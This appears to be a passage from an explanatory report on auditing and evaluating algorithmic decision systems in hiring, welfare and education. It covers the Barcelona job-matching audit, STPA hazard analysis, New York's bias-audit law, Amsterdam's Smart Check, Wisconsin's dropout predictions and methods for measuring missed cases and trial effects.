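The result for non-binary candidates looks worse but is much less certain. Analysts shortlisted only ten of their 285 entries (3.5%), compared with 11.9% for men. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to an employer, but it forwarded only about one in 200 entries even for Spanish candidates. At that rate, a group of this size would have nearly a one in four chance of having none forwarded.

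The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else must also have changed. The agency's records don't show the cause, and there is no mention in them of retraining the software. Auditors would have reached quite different conclusions about the same system in 2017 and 2022.

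### What the Barcelona audit could not establish

TalentClue did not give the agency or the auditors its matching logic, the weight it put on each signal, or the results of any fairness tests. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the platform's influence from the analysts' choices or from the mix of people who registered. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, so some of the gaps could reflect differences in these, and others could be larger than they appear.

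About 24% of entries also lacked the candidate's gender, and 14.5% lacked the country of origin. The overall shortlisting rate for men, 11.9%, is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must omit many entries in which men were shortlisted at a higher rate. The equal hiring figures are uncertain too, because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers. If the same person appears in many entries, statistical tests that treat each entry as independent will overstate how certain the results are.

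The paper's only author founded and runs Eticas, an auditing firm, though an EU research project paid for the study. The firm also makes software that helps employers comply with New York's hiring law, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. An auditing firm has a commercial interest in persuading people that they need broader and more frequent audits. That doesn't make the paper's findings wrong, but a second team should check them.

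Even so, the agency can act on the audit by starting to record search terms and filters immediately, even without knowing whether the platform or its own analysts caused the gaps.

### Looking for hazards in advance

Pass rates measure only what has already happened. To find dangers earlier, an auditor can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. It is based on the idea that the way components interact can cause an accident even if none of them has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the method and its use on an aircraft's wheel brakes.

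*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI by trying it on a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump and software that generates images. The method's four parts can be applied to a system for detecting benefit fraud.

A loss is damage to something the people involved value. Here an eligible family could lose its income, an honest person could end up with a fraud record, or the public could pay people who aren't entitled to the money. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a suspended payment on a valid claim.

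The control structure is a diagram of who can act on what, and what information comes back. Managers set the threshold and decide how many cases to open each week, the software flags claims, and caseworkers suspend payments. Claimants' evidence, phone calls and appeal results should reach the managers.

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. In STPA, the analyst considers four ways this can happen. The last part of the analysis, the loss scenario, describes why it would happen.

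| Way of being unsafe | Example for suspending a payment | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The agency keeps paying a claimant who has moved abroad | The evidence is in another department's files |
| Someone takes it and causes a hazard | The agency suspends a valid claim | The claimant booked a flight but did not take it |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A caseworker suspends the payment before checking payroll records | A manager moved the check to save time |
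| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The payment is still suspended after the claimant has proved her case | Her evidence is in a queue that nobody measures |

Each reason leads to a requirement. For example, the software could prevent a payment from being suspended until a caseworker has recorded a payroll check. If the number of calls per case suddenly doubles, the agency could stop opening cases until a manager has found out why. HMRC had this warning but did not act on it.

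Three of the four examples are easy to think of because they happened at HMRC. A better test is whether people can find such problems in a system that has not caused a scandal. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Avola, a tool that a Dutch city uses to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules taken from the law and does not learn from past cases.

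In its public register of algorithms, the city emphasised that a caseworker makes the final decision. Six people from the city, ombudsman offices and civil-society groups added what they thought was missing from a map of the system. One pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to justify themselves to quality-control staff whenever they depart from Avola's recommendation.

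De Troya and colleagues built several loss scenarios from the maps and the city's documents. In one, a government database contains outdated facts about a claimant, and the caseworker misses the error because she assumes software that implements the law must be right. The claimant's complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody looks for patterns across complaints, the developer never hears of the fault. The city did not measure errors when it assessed the tool's effect on people's rights, and described them as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

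These scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. The workshops did not include claimants or the software's developers. STPA lists what could go wrong but not how often it does, so an auditor would still need pass rates and traced cases to decide which problems to fix first.

### New York's narrower audit

New York City requires a much narrower check. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers must also publish information about the audit (Mayuga, *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*, 2025) and notify candidates.

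The law requires an independent auditor to calculate the selection ratio described above, which it calls an impact ratio, for categories of race and gender. The required test covers the tool, not the search terms, the manager who reads the shortlist or the interview. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should also examine all or part of the hiring process. Some auditors do so voluntarily. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds sections on governance and risk to the required calculation.

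Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of this kind would have found Barcelona's system non-discriminatory, because men and women had similar hiring outcomes. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because the New York test concerns the people a tool selects, and Barcelona Activa did not know whom TalentClue's search had left out.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 appeared in the law's first six months. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers by Wright and colleagues, which found that 5% had posted an audit and that 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8.

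The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, a problem that *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) discusses. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. The high pass rate is also weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a poor result has good reason to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't apply, instead of publishing the result. A later study of 116 public audits, also cited by Galdón-Clavell, called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

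New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The comptroller's criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city department that enforces the law has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general (WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

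Most of these problems have little to do with how narrow the audit is. If employers can decide that a law doesn't cover them and the city seldom catches their mistakes, requiring a seven-stage audit would mainly give them a stronger reason to opt out. Anyone with the same data can also repeat a narrow test, but the test can't detect gaps that arise before or after the tool runs.

### Few audits cover the whole system

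In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. They started with 4,259 documents and had roughly 2,800 left after removing duplicates and retracted papers. Of those, 58 (about 2%) qualified.

Even this overstates the number of audits, because nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose a new approach and only about 20 apply an existing one. However, the search ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so it would have missed recent work and most of what companies do privately. Davis and colleagues also cite an earlier review of measures for responsible AI, in which 57% of the measures concerned the model and 3% concerned the full system.

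Aviation regulators require independent auditors to check how an aircraft's parts work together, against a recognised standard. By contrast, fewer than one in 20 of the AI documents referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits in them had no independent outside auditor.

### Who can see what

Access is a large part of the explanation. Vadlamani and colleagues describe what different auditors can usually see. A company's own staff can inspect the model and its training data. A contracted outside firm gets documents and controlled tests, and regulators may get more. Independent researchers and ordinary users can only try inputs and look at the outputs.

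Information about a benefits agency's slow queues and confusing letters is in the agency's files and what its staff know, so seeing the model's code would not help much with those problems. The Barcelona auditors had five years of operational records but could not see how the platform matched people. TalentClue's engineers could test the matching, but they could not follow what analysts and employers did with the results. A full audit needs both kinds of access. Nearly three-quarters of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed took an internal approach, while only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving vendors.

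Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access a condition of buying a system. An agency has the most power over a vendor before it signs the contract, though a small agency may have little even then. Vendors may object that their matching logic is a trade secret, but Davis and colleagues point out that auditors of medical devices and company computer systems routinely get full access. The EU court's solution for credit agencies, which lets a regulator or court see the secret details, could also work here.

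### Cost, blame and the missing pass mark

Whole-system audits take time. For the insulin pump alone, the lead researcher on *From Silos to Systems* met two specialists every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Working through a checklist can also be a lot of work. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) lists 56 criteria. A city with dozens of minor tools can't do all this for each one.

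A short check is enough for a tool that sorts reports of dumped rubbish, but one that stops people's income deserves a full audit. If tracing a case takes three hours, a sample of 60 would take one person about five weeks. HMRC expected to spend £28 million on its child benefit checks, so a few such samples would have added almost nothing to the cost. Keeping better records would probably cost more, but an agency needs many of those records to run the system anyway.

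A more serious worry is that auditing every stage leaves nobody responsible for the outcome. If the report attributes a failure to a combination of the data, the deadline, the software and the staff, each office can blame another. The audit itself can have the same problem. Nearly two-thirds of the documents in the scoping review describe several parties sharing the work, often including the system's own developers, and it is rarely clear who answers for the result. STPA helps somewhat because each unsafe action has a named controller. The auditor can also assign every finding to a person with the power to change that stage, and one official should answer for the whole path. In the teams of AI agents described earlier, designating a safety lead helped more than telling every agent that it was responsible.

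There is also no agreed standard for passing an audit. The 0.8 mark has no equivalent in EU or Spanish law, and it does not apply to waiting times or mistaken suspensions. Even for fairness, auditors can disagree about the right measure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants, citing racial disparities in false positive rates. Its developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. COMPAS could therefore pass or fail an audit depending on which measure the auditor chose.

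Galdón-Clavell would let organisations choose their own methods and benchmarks as long as they justify their choices. This allows for the differences between a hospital and a job centre, but an organisation could pick a benchmark it knows it will meet.

A common standard does not solve the problem if its requirements are vague. Jin and colleagues studied five audits of software that American crime laboratories use to compare a suspect's DNA with a sample from a crime scene. All five could count as compliant with the relevant standard, ASB 018. Its drafters wanted laboratories to test the wider system, which includes an analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample, but the audits mainly tested the software. The drafters also wanted laboratories to limit the software's use where it had performed badly, but none of the audits set such limits. These gaps were possible because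 the standard required laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they could do with little or no testing. Judges may then take compliance as a sign that the evidence is reliable.

A useful requirement must be specific enough that an institution can fail it. HMRC's equality assessment, which mentioned a small administrative burden, would have satisfied a rule that an agency must "consider the impact on claimants". HMRC would have found it much harder to satisfy, on paper alone, a rule that it must trace 60 suspended claims, publish how many were valid, and halt new suspensions if more than a set share were valid.

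## Measuring whether a system improves outcomes

An audit can follow a claim from application to appeal without establishing whether the system has made anyone better off. Nobody can observe how the same claimant would have fared without the system, so evaluators compare groups of people. The reliability of that comparison depends on how people ended up in each group.

### Four designs

| Design | What it can establish | What it needs | How it can mislead |
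|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Which live cases the model would flag, and how often it would be right | Live data and a way to check the results | Nobody acts on the scores, so the effect of acting remains unknown |
| Randomized or staggered introduction | The average effect of introducing the system | Many cases or offices, some of which have to wait | Staff may ignore the tool, or apply what they learn from it to the comparison group |
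| Comparison around a threshold | The effect of a label on borderline cases | A fixed cut-off with many cases close to it | Something else may change at the same cut-off |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | How many cases the system misses | Staff time and a reliable way to find the truth | If misses are rare, a small sample leaves a wide range of possible answers |

In a silent run, the model scores incoming cases while staff work as before, without seeing the scores. This lets an institution find a broken data feed or an unmanageable number of flags before they harm anyone. A silent run does not test how caseworkers will respond to the flags or how a stopped payment affects a family.

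An institution can measure a system's effect on outcomes by randomly choosing which cases, caseworkers or offices use it, as researchers did for the pretrial score in Dane County. If every office will eventually get the system, the institution can randomize the order and use the offices still waiting as the comparison. The analyst has to compare offices in the same month, because otherwise a recession could look like an effect of the software. The JAMA study of WISeR compared states that the government had not chosen at random, so it needed an extra check for other causes.

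A rough formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. With n people in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. Suppose the benefits agency wants to know whether telephoning first, instead of suspending payments, cuts the share of wrongly flagged families who fall behind on rent from 10% to 7%. It needs about 1,400 families in each group, and its 4,900 mistaken flags would provide enough.

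Trials that randomize whole schools or offices need more people, because people in the same place resemble each other. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, describe a trial of dropout warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but there was no effect on suspensions or low grades. With m students per school and a correlation of ρ between students in the same school, the required sample grows by a factor of

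1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ were 0.02 (an assumed figure), those 38,000 students would provide only about as much information as 3,300 independent ones, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The schools also had trouble implementing the systems.

Liu and colleagues report a clearer result from a trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised graduation by 7 percentage points over six years. Students in the programme received advice as well as predictions, so the result supports the combination but does not show how much the predictions contributed.

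An institution that cannot randomize may be able to estimate a flag's effect by comparing cases just above and just below its threshold. If the benefits agency flags claims with scores above 0.30, claims at 0.299 and 0.301 are nearly identical, but only the second gets a flag. A jump in outcomes at the threshold is evidence of the flag's effect. The comparison fails if caseworkers can adjust scores to cross the threshold or if another rule uses the same cut-off. It also provides little information about cases with scores far from the threshold.

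### The claims nobody checked

None of these designs fully solves the problem of selective labels. Suppose the benefits agency investigates only its 6,700 flagged claims. It can calculate its precision, about 27%, but it cannot know that it missed 200 ineligible claims among the other 93,300. Its records are compatible with any number of missed claims from zero to 93,300, and therefore with any sensitivity from 100% down to 2%.

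Now the agency picks 1,000 unflagged claims at random and checks them as carefully as the flagged ones. It should find about two ineligible claims. The table shows what it could then conclude, and what a larger sample would add.

| Unflagged claims checked | Ineligible claims found | Missed claims, best estimate | Missed claims, 95% range | Sensitivity, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Unknown | 0–93,300 (all possible values) | 2–100% (all possible values) |
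| 1,000 | 2 | 187 | 23–670 | 73–99% |
| 10,000 | 21 | 196 | 120–300 | 86–94% |

The first 1,000 checks rule out most of the possible answers, including all the disastrous ones. But they can't distinguish a system that misses one ineligible claim in four from one that misses hardly any. The sample also has about a 12% chance of containing no ineligible claims. By a common rule of thumb, if n checks find none, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so the agency could still be missing about 280 ineligible claims.

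At 100 reviews a day, the smaller sample would take ten working days. Nearly everyone in it has a valid claim, so the agency should keep paying claimants during the review and check existing records before asking them for anything. It could also review a larger share of the claims just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, if it weights each result by the number of claims that result represents.

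Without a sample, the agency must rely on assumptions. Suppose that 5% of the flagged claims closest to the threshold turn out to be ineligible. If claims with lower scores are never more likely to be ineligible, then at most 5% of the unflagged claims, or 4,665, are ineligible. Sensitivity is then at least 28%, a much weaker guarantee than the 73% from the sample.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an institution with missing outcome data can still tell that a better algorithm exists. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong labels in each of two groups, and fairness by the gap between the groups' flag rates. The institution knows the flag rates, so only the accuracy is uncertain. They derive a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm one of the best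 available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. If none would, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Suppose the agency flags 1,000 claims of a certain type in each of two equally large groups, and only 5% of them are ineligible. If it stopped flagging this type, it would make 950 fewer mistaken flags in each group and miss 50 more ineligible claims. Errors would fall by 900 in each group and the gap in flag rates would stay the same, regardless of how many unchecked claims are ineligible. However, counting errors this way treats a missed claim as no worse than a mistaken flag.

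The three economists need stronger assumptions to estimate all the best trade-offs. They must assume that, among people with the same recorded features, those whose outcomes the institution learns are no different from the rest, and that every kind of case has some chance of being checked. The benefits agency does not meet the second condition because it never checks a claim below its threshold. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its software and applications to real data are still in development. Other researchers have derived limits on a model's error rates under various assumptions about which outcomes are missing. Random checks are much simpler and meet both conditions.

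### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it estimates every public middle-school student's probability of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income and school size. Schools can look up the results online, and counsellors use them mainly to decide which new high-school students to help first. The state recommends starting with students labelled high risk but doesn't prescribe the kind of help.

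Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 students whom the system had scored in eighth grade and whose graduation results were known. The predictions ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80.

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | Under 70% |

The scores understated students' chances of graduating, though students with higher scores did graduate more often. But among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White students scored about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached these White students before the others, although both groups were at equal risk.

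The system adds a margin of error, usually 0.03, on either side of each student's estimated probability. It labels the student high risk if the whole range is below 0.785, low risk if the whole range is above it, and moderate risk otherwise. To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared students within 0.01 on either side of a cut-off between labels, in districts that had logged on to the system at least once a year.

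| Change in label | Students compared | Effect on graduation, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harm. The study would have needed roughly four times as many students near the cut-off to have a good chance of detecting a gain of that size. The estimates don't cover students with much lower scores, who may have benefited more or less. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to give labelled students useful help.

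They then tested whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Each model then picked the 11% of students it rated as highest risk from a separate test set of about 40,000.

| Students picked by | Graduated on time | Attendance | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with all the data | 61% | 88% | 63% |
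| The school and district model | 68% | 91% | 52.5% |

Each list has about 4,400 students. If help raises every student's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, helping the students on either list would produce about 220 more graduates, even though the first model is more accurate. This assumes that help works equally well for both lists. If help instead worked for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time, it would produce about 215 more graduates from the first list and about 176 from the second. But students on the second list had better test scores and attendance, and Perdomo and colleagues think they may be easier to help.

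School-level targeting overlooks struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of students in the test set were ones it did not pick, even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. However, it requires less personal data and can direct money towards smaller classes or better buildings as well as tutoring. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level targeting was "much more actionable". The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the researchers warn against assuming the same pattern in places such as New York City.

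### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications with a score above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but a flag did not stop a payment.

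Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project using code and results that the city supplied. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. How fairly the model treated people without Dutch citizenship depended on the measure of fairness used.

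| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly select a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly select someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The old manual process had different biases and wrongly selected women more often than men.

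To correct the model, the City of Amsterdam changed the weight of past cases in the training data. Applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less if they had needed investigation and for more if they had not. When the city tested the new model on the same applications as before, most of the gap had disappeared. However, the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. In the Dutch algorithm register, the city still described the model as more even-handed than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and better than staff at choosing cases.

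From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one found a problem hardly changed. The city announced in late November that it was shelving the project.

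The threshold may be part of the explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, but the manual process flagged only about 7% of claimants, so a threshold of 0.56 probably flagged too many people. Raising it would have been easy. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it could be chance, or the applicants that summer may have differed from those two years earlier.

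In the pilot, the model replaced the manual process completely, so the city could not see how staff would have handled the same applications. Sending a random half of them to staff would have made the cause easier to find, because the city could have separated the model's effect from a change in the applicants. Even so, three months of live use revealed faults that the earlier test had missed, and the city acted on them.

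### Fairness corrections from outside the model

Amsterdam owned its model and could retrain it, but many institutions buy a model from a supplier and can only adjust the scores it returns. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such adjustments achieve by applying six fairness corrections to a dropout warning system, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They did this without looking inside the model or retraining it, as a typical contract would require.

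The corrections moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two corrections favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. Small, marginalized groups remained poorly served.

A fairness measure can improve while fewer struggling students get help. Suppose a college flags students to see an adviser, and it flags 20 of 100 in one group and 40 of 100 in another, where more students are struggling. To equalize the rates, it then flags 30 in each group. If five of the ten students who lose their flags are struggling, and only one of the ten who gain them is, the rates are equal but four more struggling students go without an adviser.

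McConvey and colleagues studied one college and simulated the limits of a supplier's contract, so other colleges may get different results. They measured who would receive a flag, so the study doesn't show whether meeting an adviser helps students graduate.

### Choosing universal credit claims to review

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays universal credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Its Targeted Case Reviews look for claims that may be fraudulent or paid at the wrong amount (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to select them (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). The department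 said that staff would make all the decisions.

The department has disclosed less about results. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these figures. According to the reply, the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This could still be true if a model selected claims for review and staff then decided which ones to refer.

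The reply did give the overall rate of benefit fraud, which had fallen to 2.2% from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22. But the department was also hiring counter-fraud staff and extending its reviews, so the fall cannot show what any one measure achieved. The department did publish a fairness assessment of an earlier model, which looks for risky requests for advance payments (DWP, *Universal Credit Advances Model*). In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), the chair of Parliament's spending committee argues that departments need to be open about machine learning to keep the public's trust.

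A convincing test of the new model could be fairly small. CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* reports that the department assumed, for planning, that about 30% of reviewed claims would be incorrect. By the formula above, the department could detect an increase to 35% by reviewing about 1,400 claims chosen by the model and 1,400 chosen in the usual way. It should choose both sets at the same time and not tell reviewers which is which. A third set, drawn at random from the remaining claims, would show what both methods miss.

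Even then, the share of incorrect claims would not measure how a review affects the person. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whom the department reviewed repeatedly over two years, although her GP had warned that she was a suicide risk. The first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, so it would count as a success if the measure were errors found or money saved. The official complaints examiner later found that the department had given her wrong advice and ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team. The department apologised and told her it would not review her again.

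The article does not connect her case to the AI model. But a test could easily record how often the model selects the same person again, how long each review lasts, and how many people ask for support.

### Objections to trials

Trials can be slow. A student scored in eighth grade takes at least four years to finish high school on time, and the Georgia State trial lasted six years. Evaluators can use earlier outcomes such as attendance, but an early gain may not lead to later ones. The trial in 73 schools reduced chronic absence without improving grades. Other outcomes can be measured much sooner. A benefits agency can find out within weeks how long families waited for their money.

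Much of the delay also comes from starting the evaluation late. If Wisconsin had introduced its system in randomly chosen districts first, it could have made a fair comparison as soon as the first students with scores graduated in 2018. An institution that can't train all its offices at once has to introduce a system in stages anyway, and choosing the order at random takes little extra work.

A second worry is that a trial denies some people help. If 800 pupils qualify for 500 tutoring places, 300 will miss out under any rule, and a lottery among pupils with similar needs is at least as fair as first come, first served. If there are places for everyone and good evidence that tutoring works, the school should not withhold it, but it can still compare two ways of choosing whom to tutor first. Some actions may also harm the people they are applied to. When an agency suspends payments, the comparison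 group may be better off, and the agency should decide in advance how many mistaken suspensions would end the trial.

The supplier may also replace the model before the trial ends. Results for one version can't guarantee that the next is safe, but they can still be informative, because the letters, deadlines and help often stay the same and can account for much of the effect. The agency can also run the new version on the same claims as the old one, without using its labels, and count how many differ. If only 2% do, and staff see only the label, the update directly affects 2,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims. A new trial can focus on those claims, using the old label for a random half and the new label for the rest.

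For a system that changes every few months, the institution could permanently keep a small random share of cases on the previous procedure and check a random sample of unflagged cases each year. With small samples, it will detect a disaster quickly but may have to combine results from several versions to detect a modest benefit.
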